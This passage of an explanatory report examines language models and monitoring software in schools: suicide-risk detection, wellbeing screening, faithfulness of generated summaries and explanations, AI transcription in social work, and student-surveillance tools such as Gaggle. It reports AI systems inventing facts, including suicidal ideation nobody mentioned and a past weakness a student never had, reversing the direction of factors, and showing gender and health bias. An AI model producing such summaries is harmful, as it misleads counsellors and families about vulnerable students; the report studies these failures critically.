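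*Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which combined the sound of the voice with the words and was 74% accurate. For the words, the language model DeepSeek-R1 marked whether each answer about distress mentioned self-harm, pressure from family or friends, social support, unhealthy ways of coping, or exercise, and quoted the passage it relied on. In the team's earlier cross-validation tests, predictions from these five marks alone were 65% accurate.

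An accuracy of 74% is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it leaves about one adolescent in four with the wrong label. In a school, where far fewer than half of students are at risk, most flags from a system this accurate would be false alarms. The language model's task was also easier because the adolescents had been asked directly about distress. Its marks depend on what they disclosed, so a student who concealed self-harm would get the same mark as one who had never self-harmed.

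### Studies with real students

Few studies have tested language models on what students write for school, and the largest ones concern university students. *CS-Guide* (Chacko and Haiduc, 2025) presents a system for computer science students who report their grades and write a short journal entry each week. The system uses language models to extract information from the entries and recommends help, including referrals to health and wellness services. On about 20,000 entries collected over four years, its recommendations for first-year students reached an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of up to 97%. Here the score measures whether the system recommended the right kind of help, not whether it correctly judged how a student felt or whether the help worked.

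*Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent LLM Strategies for Automated Student Reflection Assessment* (2025) scored 5,278 reflections from 377 students at Kyushu University in Japan, but for course understanding and engagement, not wellbeing. Tang (2026), in *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being*, proposed a system for a university campus in which a survey chatbot passes signs of distress to language models for assessment. The models were tested on an existing set of research interviews and case studies, so the results do not show how well the system would detect distress in that campus's students.

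The most relevant study of schoolchildren used the sort of note in the example record. In *Predicting adolescent depressive symptoms using teacher-reported textual descriptions of abnormal behaviors*, Wumaierjiang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked 178 teachers in Tianjin, China, to each describe up to five students who worried them. The 441 students, aged 12 to 18, then completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The best model identified 97% of the students who scored 10 or more, and 92% of the students it flagged had scored that high. This model was a random forest, which is an older kind of machine learning and not a language model, and it used word frequencies to make its predictions.

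These numbers are less impressive than they look because teachers had chosen students they were already worried about, so 72% scored above the cut-off. Flagging every student would have had a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 72%. The study cannot show how the model would perform on notes about a whole class, and it includes no troubled students whom teachers had missed. The paper also contains errors that make its results hard to trust. It gives 316 as the number of students above the cut-off in one place and the number below it in another, and it prints the wrong formula for precision.

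In *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors*, Ignashina, Bondaronek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find symptoms in 85 clinical notes on 22 patients aged 15 to 17, using human annotation as the reference standard. Guilt and self-loathing seldom appeared in the notes, because a clinician usually has to ask about them. If these feelings seldom appear in hospital notes, they are unlikely to appear in a teacher's notes.

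### What the example record supports

The example record contains two pieces of evidence about wellbeing: a low belonging score in a school survey, and a staff note that the student "seems withdrawn since moving house". This evidence supports some statements about the student much better than others.

| Statement | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|
| The student gave low ratings for belonging in a school survey. | Yes. |
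| A staff member thought the student seemed withdrawn after a house move. | Yes, as one adult's impression. |
| The student feels they do not belong at school. | Fairly well, because the student answered for themselves. The feeling may have changed since the survey. |
| The student is withdrawn. | Weakly. The student may be quiet around staff and lively with friends. |
| The house move made the student withdrawn. | No. The note gives the order of events, not the cause. |
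| The student is lonely or has no friends. | No. A person can have friends and still feel out of place. |
| The student is depressed. | No. The record contains no answers about symptoms. |
| There are no concerns about self-harm. | No. The record does not mention self-harm, and it does not show that anyone asked. |

A generated summary can overstate the evidence without inventing facts. "Socially isolated following a house move" is close to the wording of the note, but it presents an impression as a fact and suggests that the move caused the isolation. Ding and colleagues recommend that systems separate what they observed from what they inferred, and state what the evidence does not establish. For this student, a summary could report the survey answer and the staff member's impression, mention difficulty settling in as one possibility, and add that the record does not show how the student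 feels about the move.

The survey score is stronger evidence of how the student feels than the note is, even though it is just a number. The note has more detail, and a language model can do more with it, but it records someone else's guess about the student's feelings.

### Screening text or asking the student

One argument for screening text is that it could identify students who never ask for help. In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) cite research that over two-thirds of people who die by suicide had no contact with professional mental health care in the year before. They also cite research in which 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts in a structured interview or in their medical records. Wumaierjiang's team adds that depressed adolescents may hide their distress on a questionnaire for fear of stigma, that testing a whole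 school takes class time and specialists' time, and that a questionnaire records mood only at the time it is completed. A teacher may notice a change weeks before a student would score above the questionnaire's cut-off.

Blum and colleagues trained a model on a Dutch help forum for 12- to 18-year-olds to predict which users would later post about suicidal thoughts or behaviour, using only what each user had previously written or replied to. It identified 71% of those users, but only 10% of the users it flagged went on to write such a post. A general-purpose language model given the titles and tags of the same discussions, without special training, identified 21%. The study checked these predictions against another model's classification of the later posts, so it did not establish who was actually in danger.

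The researchers argue that missing a case is far worse than checking a false alarm. That is reasonable if checking means a gentle conversation, but less so if it means calling the police. The users they studied had also already sought help on a forum, so they poorly represent students who tell nobody. Screening text cannot identify a student who writes nothing personal.

A validated questionnaire lets a school ask students directly how they feel. Researchers have compared the PHQ-9 with clinical diagnoses, so a school can find out how often a given cut-off is wrong. Students also know they are being asked and can decline. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from clinical settings that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, although staff sometimes worry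 that it will put the idea into a student's head. A school that asks about suicide must be ready to respond the same day to a student who says yes.

A fair comparison would give the same students both a text screen and a questionnaire and then have a clinician interview them, but none of these studies did this. The two methods can also work together. Wumaierjiang and colleagues propose using teachers' notes only to help decide who gets a questionnaire, with a clinical interview after that. *Capturing additional variance in impact of adolescent depression from free text* (Matar, Lossio-Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to examine what adolescents' and parents' written answers add to a standard list of symptoms. Those answers respond to a question about depression, and the adolescents know why they are writing them.

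## Do generated summaries match the records they describe?

A generated summary is faithful if it agrees with the record or calculation it describes. Faithfulness is a lower standard than truth, because a faithful summary can repeat a staff note that was wrong. But a school can check it, since the school has the file and the vendor or the state has the calculation.

Suppose the student in the example record also has a risk score. Average attendance at the school is 85%, so this student's 88% reduced their calculated risk. A generated summary could then be wrong in four ways.

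| Error | Sentence in the summary | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The student had a suspension in the spring." | The record contains no suspension. |
| Omission | "The student's grades have fallen, and teachers have written two behaviour referrals." | Both facts are correct, but the low belonging score and the note about the house move are missing. |
| Reversed direction | "Attendance of 88% adds to the student's risk." | In the calculation, attendance lowered the risk. |
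| Unsupported cause | "The student's grades fell because of the house move." | The record gives no reason for the fall in grades. |

A counsellor with the file open can catch the invented suspension. The omission is easier to overlook because every word of the summary is true. The counsellor cannot detect the reversed direction from the file alone, because the 88% figure is correct and most people would assume it counts against the student. The claim about the house move might be correct, but someone would have to talk to the student to find out.

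### Checking an explanation against the calculation

A program can easily catch a summary that reverses the direction of a result if it has the calculation behind that result. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) describes a system built around this kind of check. The paper's main example estimates how much taking advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of enrolling at a four-year college.

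An ordinary statistical model first makes an estimate for each student. A second calculation splits that estimate into a baseline, which is the average for all students, a contribution from each important fact about the student, and a residual that the contributions do not explain. The researchers illustrate the split with a student whose predicted chance of enrolling at college is 31%:

0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 − 0.02 + 0.01

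The average student has a 23% chance. For this student, strong earlier results in mathematics add nine percentage points, low family income subtracts two, and one point remains unexplained. To find how much mathematics results contribute, the method takes students with similar results, shifts those results slightly and records how the estimate changes. Adding up these small changes across the whole range gives the contribution of any particular result.

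A large language model then turned about 7,300 of these breakdowns into prose. It could cite at most five contributions per student and interpret them only with stock phrases that the researchers had derived from the statistical model, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits". Finally, the researchers trained a much smaller language model on the results to generate the estimate, breakdown, explanation and a recommendation from only the facts about a student. This model runs on a laptop without an internet connection, so the student's record never has to leave the school.

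One part of the audit checks that the numbers add up, that each cited factor appears with its value and contribution, and that every number in the prose comes from the breakdown. Other parts check whether the cited factors are the influential ones, whether the recommendation is right, and whether the system recommends the course to students it would harm. Of 1,834 explanations for students outside the training data, 98.8% passed the check on numbers and factors. The failures were minor, such as a word that gave the wrong direction for a small contribution.

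This pass rate doesn't show that the explanations match the original statistical model, because the check compares the prose only with the breakdown that the small model generated. The small model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.71 with the original model's, and the two agreed on the leading factor for 81% of students. For about one student in five, the explanation gave a different main reason from the original model's, and nearly all of those explanations still passed.

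An explanation can also pass the audit but leave something out. Pan and colleagues print the full breakdown for one student, whose estimated benefit from advanced mathematics is 21.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 22.9. The prose explanation includes five contributions but omits the residual of 2.0 points, so the numbers in the text add up to only 19.5. The omitted residual is larger than one of the five contributions included. The explanation also says that attending a private school "lowers the benefit", although the researchers warn that the breakdown shows statistical associations, not causes.

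To test whether well-written explanations indicate accurate estimates, the researchers simulated students whose true benefit they knew. When the small model learned from the true benefits, its estimates correlated with them at 0.91 or higher, and its explanations never cited an irrelevant factor. When it learned from a realistic statistical model, the correlation fell to about 0.72, and about 26% of the factors cited were irrelevant. In both cases 99.8% of the explanations passed the check on numbers and factors, so a school could not have told which system's estimates were more accurate by reading the explanations or running this check.

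The recommendations were worse than the explanations. The statistical model recommended advanced mathematics to 1,800 of the 1,834 students and advised the other 34 against it. The small model recommended it to all 1,834. It therefore matched the statistical model for 98.1% of students, as would any rule that recommends the course to everyone. In a simulation where about 97% of students benefited, the small model recommended the intervention to every student who would have been clearly harmed. The statistical model had already recommended it to 93% of them.

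An early-warning system could fail in the same way, with more serious results. If 2% of students are in trouble, a system that always answers "no concern" is right 98% of the time but misses every student in trouble. The researchers did not test such a system, but they recommend comparing any accuracy figure with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

### When favourable facts become risks

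A simpler design gives a general-purpose language model the calculated contributions and tells it to explain them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) examined one such explanation of a credit score. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The scoring model estimated a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan raised the estimated risk almost three times as much as any other factor.

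The generated explanation did not mention the size of the loan. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plans for a venture, but all three had lowered the risk in the calculation. The researchers could check four claims, and only the one about renting a home had the right direction. They suspect that the model relied on general ideas about lending, such as that ventures are risky, even when the calculation contradicted them. This was a single case with a small, weak model, and Pratama and Tseng note that it cannot show how often such failures happen.

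*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports error rates, and one of its four datasets describes secondary-school students in Portugal. A statistical model predicted which students would fail their final year, and the researchers imagined that the school would send those students to remedial classes. Five language models then explained the prediction for 100 of them. Each language model received the student's facts, the predicted risk, and the three most influential factors, with how much each contributed to the prediction.

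| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.3% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 93.5% | 72.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 71.0% | 57.3% |

All five models copied the facts fairly well, and the weaker ones made mistakes mainly in explaining what the facts meant. Today's strongest models are newer than these five and probably do better. But even Claude, at 97.7% accuracy, got the direction wrong for about seven of the 300 factors it explained, so up to seven of the 100 students would have read a false reason for their label.

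In 86% of the direction errors across the four datasets, the models presented a favourable factor as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In a third of the student cases, all three leading factors pointed towards passing, probably because the researchers flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. This left the models with little evidence to explain why those students needed remedial classes. Two of the models invented a weakness, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

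Schools that set a low threshold to avoid missing cases will often flag students who have no specific problem. In Wisconsin, most students labeled high-risk went on to graduate. For some of them, an accurate explanation of the label would have been that nothing in particular was wrong and the threshold was cautious.

The explanations also differed between groups of students. Although the researchers told GPT-4o mini that health had played no part in the prediction, it mentioned health in 28% of explanations for students in fair or poor health, compared with 2% for healthier students. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that health affected the result. GPT-4.1, one of the more accurate models, used slightly less positive language about boys, and changing a girl's label to "boy" made the language about her similarly less positive. Both differences largely disappeared when the researchers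 removed sex and health from the instructions. This precaution is easy to take, but it did not remove other errors, which came from the students' grades and circumstances.

Pratama and Tseng propose running three automatic checks on each explanation before anyone sees it. Every factor it mentions must be one the model was given, each factor's direction must match the calculation, and the most important factor must appear. If the explanation fails, the system prints a fixed template instead. These checks would have blocked the credit explanation, and a school could reasonably demand them from a vendor.

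The checks depend on the calculation having a definite main reason to report. On the credit data, two standard methods of calculating contributions agreed on eight of the top ten factors but ranked different ones first. The loan's internal grade also captured much of the effect of past defaults, so an explanation could match the calculation perfectly without mentioning past defaults.

### When the language model makes the estimate

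Some summaries describe what a student has learned, for example that they have mastered fractions but still struggle with negative numbers. Tutoring software traditionally bases such statements on knowledge tracing, which estimates a student's mastery of each skill from their sequence of right and wrong answers and updates the estimate after every answer. A language model can generate a separate assessment from the same sequence.

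*Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a specialised knowledge-tracing model with Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, on about 450,000 answers from school students who used an online mathematics platform in 2009–10. Llama was tested both as released and after extra training on the students' answers. Each model had to predict whether a student's next answer would be right.

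| | Knowledge-tracing model | Llama 3 8B as released | Llama 3 8B with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Correct predictions | 75% | 64% | 72% |
| Share of wrong answers it predicted | 64% | 20% | 64% |
| Updates in the wrong direction | 41% | 50% | 45% |
| Training time | 51 seconds | None | 198 hours |

An update goes in the wrong direction if estimated mastery falls after a right answer or rises after a wrong one. At one point, the Llama model with extra training lowered its estimate of a student's skill in multiplying and dividing integers to 50% just after the student answered correctly. A teacher who read a summary at that moment would have wrongly concluded that a student who was doing well was struggling. The version without the extra training erred the other way, predicting correct answers so often that it missed four out of five wrong ones.

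The specialised model was clearly better at prediction, but Hooshyar and colleagues overstate its performance when they call its updates stable and "directionally correct". Its updates went in the wrong direction 41% of the time, not much less than the untrained language model's 50%.

The comparison also put the language model at a disadvantage. Llama 3 8B is old and small by current standards, and it had to reply with a single digit, without any reasoning. The prompts gave each question's number and skill but not its text. The researchers cite another study in which GPT-4 matched specialised models at predicting the next answer when given richer text. Their results therefore leave open whether today's best models can follow a student's progress. But a school has no reason to assume that a fluent progress report is based on a good estimate. The researchers sensibly suggest that a specialised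 model estimate mastery and a language model put the result into words.

### Why a preferred explanation may still be wrong

Teachers may prefer generated explanations to those written by other teachers. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Deriyeva and Paassen (2025) showed 12 people with university teaching experience a dashboard of students' skills. Each participant saw it without explanations, with explanations by human teachers, and with explanations by the language model Qwen 32B. They preferred the generated text to the human teachers' text by a wide margin, with an effect size of 1.34 for explanations of students' skills and 0.95 for recommendations about what to study next.

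The study used questionnaires to measure satisfaction and trust, but did not measure whether the explanations were correct. Readers can judge whether an explanation is clear, detailed and useful, but they need to compare it with the calculation to check its accuracy. An explanation that reverses the direction of a factor's effect can read just as well as a correct one. The credit explanation that presented three favourable factors as unfavourable was fluent and suitably cautious. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with tutors, people were more likely to accept a wrong verdict when it came with written reasons.

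Deriyeva and Paassen suggest that participants liked the generated text because it was longer and more detailed, and they acknowledge that the teachers' explanations were imperfect. Participants saw only two simulated students, so they had few chances to notice a mistake. A better test would be to insert errors into some of the explanations and check whether educators rated those lower. If they did not, a school could not treat their preference as evidence of accuracy.

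The result still matters for schools because an accurate chart does not help a teacher who cannot understand it, while an explanation that teachers enjoy reading may lead them to use data they would otherwise ignore. This is a good reason to offer generated explanations, provided there is evidence other than reader satisfaction that they are accurate.

### What happened in social work

The closest evidence from everyday practice comes from British social work, where many social workers now use tools that record a conversation and write the official note. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a study of these tools in February 2026. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, presented the findings in CELCIS's webinar on children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers and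 the rest with council managers and technical experts. *Scribe and prejudice?*, by the institute's associate director (Parker, 2026), adds that the study covered 17 local authorities. It also reports that councils were adopting the tools quickly and that 85 councils were already using the same product.

One social worker found that a generated record described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker removed the passage before the record reached the council's system. Other records contained the wrong people's names. Some focused on the weather or a family's pets instead of the important point, that the parents' arguments were distressing the child. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

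Every council's safeguard was to have the social worker check the record, but no one had defined what checking involved. Some people skimmed the text for two minutes and pasted it into the system, while others compared it line by line with what they remembered. None of the interviewees thought errors had slipped through in their own work, but some had seen possible errors in colleagues' records, so they cannot all be right about how well people check. The pattern is consistent with automation bias, but overwork would explain it equally well.

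The time these tools save also depends on how carefully social workers check the output. Some reported spending half as long on documents, others occasionally saved two or three minutes, and those who checked every line sometimes saved nothing. A director who introduced a tool in Dumfries and Galloway said at the webinar that staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week. Interviewees also described paying more attention to families because they no longer had to take notes. These benefits are real, but when staff only skim the output, some of the time a council records as saved comes from skipping checks.

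Nobody knows how often the errors occur, because interviews cannot provide a rate and councils mostly evaluate whether the tools save time. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". Error rates may also rise after a pilot. The British government uses a language model to summarise asylum cases, and *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, found higher error rates in later samples than in the pilot. Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026.

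Even a careful reader can't see some faults. Parker warns that slight but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a plain mistake. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) ran an identity-swap test for gender on summaries of real care notes. Google's Gemma described men's health needs in more serious terms than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. As with the behaviour plans for "Annie" and "Lakeesha", each summary could look reasonable by itself. People may get less help when a summary plays down their needs, so a model that did this to girls' pastoral notes could cause schools to miss more girls who need help. Rickman's notes concerned adults in long-term care, so schools would have to run the same test on their own kinds of records.

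Some of the social work findings do not apply to schools. Tools that transcribe speech can mishear accents and names, a problem that does not arise with typed records. Much of a school's data is also numerical, so a program can check every attendance rate and grade in a summary against the database, while no such check exists for a summary of a conversation.

Mistakes in generated summaries are harder to notice in schools than in social work. A social worker who was in the room can remember that nobody mentioned suicide, and so can catch a generated note that wrongly mentions it. A school counsellor can't check a summary from memory in this way when the file was written by a dozen colleagues over three years. A family's right to correct a record only helps if someone notices the mistake.

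Teachers would probably check summaries unevenly too, because they are as short of time as social workers and would adopt these tools for the same reason. Schools can reduce the amount of checking by having a program verify the figures and by showing the source beside each claim, as the Turku tool did with essays. The example student's counsellor would then see "seems withdrawn since moving house" next to the model's version and could compare the two in a few seconds.

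## Evidence from monitoring software in schools

Monitoring software scans students' writing for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, and the adults who receive its alerts have to decide whether a student is in danger or was, for example, writing fiction. A mistake can do more damage than wrongly flagging a student as likely to drop out, because some alerts lead to arrest or forced hospitalization.

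### From a scan to an alert

Gaggle's software covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 American school districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how it works. A machine-learning program scans what students write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices when they log into a school account. If the program detects a possible problem, it sends a screenshot to a Gaggle reviewer. If the reviewer thinks the problem might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and phones school officials if danger seems imminent. In rare cases, when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

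Other products follow similar steps but differ in how much they scan and who looks at the result. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies between February and June 2024.

| What the company reported | Companies, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Monitors students around the clock, wherever they are | 12 |
| Scans private communications such as emails and documents | 12 |
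| Uses AI to flag students' activity | 10 |
| Has its own staff review the flags | 6 |
| Monitors at least some activity on students' own computers and phones | 5 |
| Gives each student a "wellness" or "risk" score | 4 |
| Contacts the police when it sees a need | 2 |

All 14 companies automate the flagging, but four did not explain how. GoGuardian was one of the four, though it did report having human reviewers. More than 7,000 schools or districts used its products in 2021. Securly reported using AI on text and images, and having a feature that prompts students to think again while they are typing a harassing message. It did not report any human review.

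These descriptions come from the companies themselves and are more than two years old. The count of companies with human reviewers is probably too low, because O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle as having none, but Bryan and Lurye report that Gaggle's employees check flags before a school sees them.

### Students' conversations with AI

Securly now also scans what students type into chatbots. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the company began letting districts set limits on students' use of AI. When a student asks for something outside those limits, a language model redirects the conversation. It gives a student who wants an assignment done general information on the topic, and advises one who asks about the dose of a medicine to talk to a trusted adult.

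Securly counted nearly 1.2 million interactions between students and AI in more than 1,300 districts from 1 December 2025 to 20 February 2026. ChatGPT accounted for 42% of them and Securly's own chat tool for 28%. Securly classified about one in five interactions as problematic, mostly because students wanted the AI to do their schoolwork. About 2% of all interactions, or some 24,000, contained possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm.

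Securly flagged 0.4% of internet searches as potentially unsafe, a fifth of the rate for AI chats. Students may confide more in a chatbot than in a search box, or the software may raise more false alarms about chats. Securly's chief executive told Klein it was too early to know, and said the company had had many years to improve its scanning of searches but was new to scanning chats. The company's count does not include how many flagged students turned out to need help, so it does not measure precision.

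In one case, a student asked a language model to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts, and Securly revealed the student's identity to the district. The alert was presumably right, but the student was already about to tell a parent.

Gaggle's alerts have also included chatbot conversations. The screenshots that Bryan and Lurye saw contained excerpts from role-play sessions with AI. Role-play is especially hard to interpret because a character's despair may be the student's own or part of the story.

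### Why most alerts can be false alarms

Few students are in crisis at any one time, so even fairly accurate software will mostly flag students who are not. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students are in crisis, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It finds 16 of the 20 and also flags 49 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 65 flagged students are in crisis, a precision of about 25%. In general:

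precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

If the base rate is 0.5%, the same software finds four of the five students in crisis and wrongly flags about 50 others, so precision falls to 7%. For half of the flagged students to be in crisis, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.6% at the higher base rate and 0.4% at the lower one.

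Human review improves precision but also discards some real cases. The table uses the illustrative assumption that reviewers dismiss 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the students in crisis.

| Per 1,000 students | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and in crisis | 16 | 4 |
| Flagged but not in crisis | 49 | 50 |
| Precision before review | 25% | 7% |
| In crisis, after review | 14.4 | 3.6 |
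| Not in crisis, after review | 9.8 | 10 |
| Precision after review | 60% | 27% |
| Sensitivity after review | 72% | 72% |

Software that scans everything a student types can easily flag 5% of students wrongly in a year, even if it rarely errs on any single item. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless item in 20,000, and a student produces 1,000 documents, messages and searches a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − (19,999/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and over four years it is about 18%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.005% per item even though its software wrongly flags nearly one student in five before graduation.

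In Vancouver, Washington, the monitoring software Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in the year to October 2024, around 10% of the district's enrolment. If 2% of students were in crisis and the software found all of them, four-fifths of the flagged students would not have been in crisis, though some may have had a lesser problem that deserved attention. At the district's arts school, about one student in four triggered an alert. One had written a short story with a mildly violent scene, and staff called her to the principal's office.

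### What happened in Lawrence, Kansas

Companies do not publish their false-alarm rates, so outsiders depend on counts kept by school districts. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, obtained one from Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework.

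Officials therefore saw some reason for concern in just over a third of the alerts, which is better than the 25% in the worked example. But if Gaggle followed its usual process, its reviewers had already removed the most obvious mistakes. Nobody counted the students in trouble whom Gaggle missed. The figure also covers incidents rather than students, and it relies on officials' judgement of what was an issue.

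Some students lost work because of these mistakes. Gaggle flagged a photography class's files for nudity, and the photos were automatically removed from the students' Google Drives. Staff called the students to the principal's office, where those who had kept copies could show that the alert was wrong. Another student, Natasha Torkzaban, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

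In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in federal court. They argue that scanning their files is an unconstitutional search and interferes with the student press. Administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists, but the students allege that the district never honoured the exemption. The district denies violating anyone's rights. Its $162,000 contract with Gaggle, signed in 2023, ended in summer 2025, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*.

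The district then moved to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing it. Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* cites a memo that limits the new software to Gmail and Google's documents and file storage, where it looks for self-harm, threats and inappropriate images. The district's lawyers argued that the switch should end the lawsuit. In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed, because the district had changed its supplier but not its behaviour. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that she dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, since the district no longer monitors them, but let the other claims against the district continue.

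Student journalists had also asked for documents about the change of software, and the district tried to charge them almost $13,000 to process the requests. Vratil ruled in June that the district had not acted in good faith when it failed to respond in time. In July, she ordered it to pay about $113,000 in the students' legal fees and costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*, 2026). The main question, whether the monitoring itself is lawful, is still open. The jury trial is set for January 2027 (Schneider, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, 2026).

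A similar attempt to get records failed in Texas. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates over free speech, sued a school district near Dallas for records about its AI monitoring. The trial court ruled for the district in March 2026, according to the institute's case page, *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District*.

### When an alert reaches the police

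In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school account when they teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. The monitoring software Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and did not let her parents talk to her until the next day. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

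Her mother blamed software that picks up words without their context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had misused the product, which he said is meant to help schools intervene before a problem becomes a police matter. Both explanations are probably partly right. The words would have alarmed any reader who did not know about the teasing, and Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. An adult who read the whole conversation might have seen that it was a joke, but the law left the school little time to check.

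Alerts can also lead to forced psychiatric examinations, which Florida law allows when people pose a risk to themselves or others. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and officers said these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. The figures do not show how many of the 72 children were in danger. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic. If so, a false alarm that leads to an examination can distress a child who was not in danger.

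The latest case comes from Beaumont, Texas. Signegy's *The Beaumont Lockdown*, a post on a blog that promotes document-signing software, reports that a Gaggle alert locked down Marshall Middle School for about an hour on 3 March 2026. Police took a boy into custody on a charge of making a terroristic threat. They found no weapons, and nobody was hurt. The post presents the case as one where police acted in time to prevent an incident. But it does not describe what the boy wrote or any sign that he planned to carry it out, so the case could equally be a prevented attack or another misread joke.

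### Exposed files and silenced students

A school that monitors its students also collects their most private writing. When Bryan and Lurye asked the Vancouver district what kinds of content Gaggle flagged, officials accidentally sent links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Gaggle had saved a screenshot with each alert, and anyone with the link could open it without a password. The students, whose names were visible, had written about depression, eating disorders, addiction and abuse.

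Gaggle has since changed its system to require a login for screenshots after 72 hours. The company keeps the links open until then so that staff who get an alert on their phones at night can respond quickly. This helps in an emergency, but anyone with a forwarded link can still see everything in the screenshot during those three days.

At least six of the Vancouver students may have revealed to school officials that they were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Another student there wrote something private in an assignment that a teacher had promised to keep confidential. Neither the teacher nor the class knew that the school was testing Gaggle, which sent an alert about the assignment to school officials. In 2023, the board voted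 to stop using the software.

Surveys suggest that such cases are not isolated. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, surveyed students and teachers for its 2022 report *Hidden Harms*. Of the LGBTQ students, 29% said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Among teachers whose schools used monitoring, 44% said police had contacted at least one student because of it. A whole school may know about a single outing or police contact, so neither figure is a rate of harm per student.

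Students who know about the software may stop looking for help online. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. A counsellor in Vancouver found Gaggle good at catching suicide and self-harm but said that students find ways around it once they know it has flagged them. Both reactions reduce the software's sensitivity, so a lack of alerts is poor evidence that a student is well.

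Patterson replies that a school's computers are the wrong place for free self-exploration, and that a school may be liable if it ignores a threat. This is a reasonable answer for a student who has their own phone and laptop. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that students with only a school device, who are often from low-income families, are likely to face more surveillance. Almost all the companies monitor school devices, but only five reported monitoring students' own computers. Reiland's father asked whether she could use a personal laptop at school instead, and the district refused.

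The difference in exposure can cause some students to get more false alarms than others, even if the software treats everyone's writing alike. Suppose a richer student and a poorer student each type 1,000 items a year, but the software monitors only 200 of the richer student's items and all of the poorer student's. If it wrongly flags one in 20,000 harmless items, the poorer student is about five times as likely to get a false alarm.

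O'Daffer and colleagues warn that AI could wrongly flag Black students more often than other students, but their study examined websites and did not test any product for bias.

### Have these systems saved lives?

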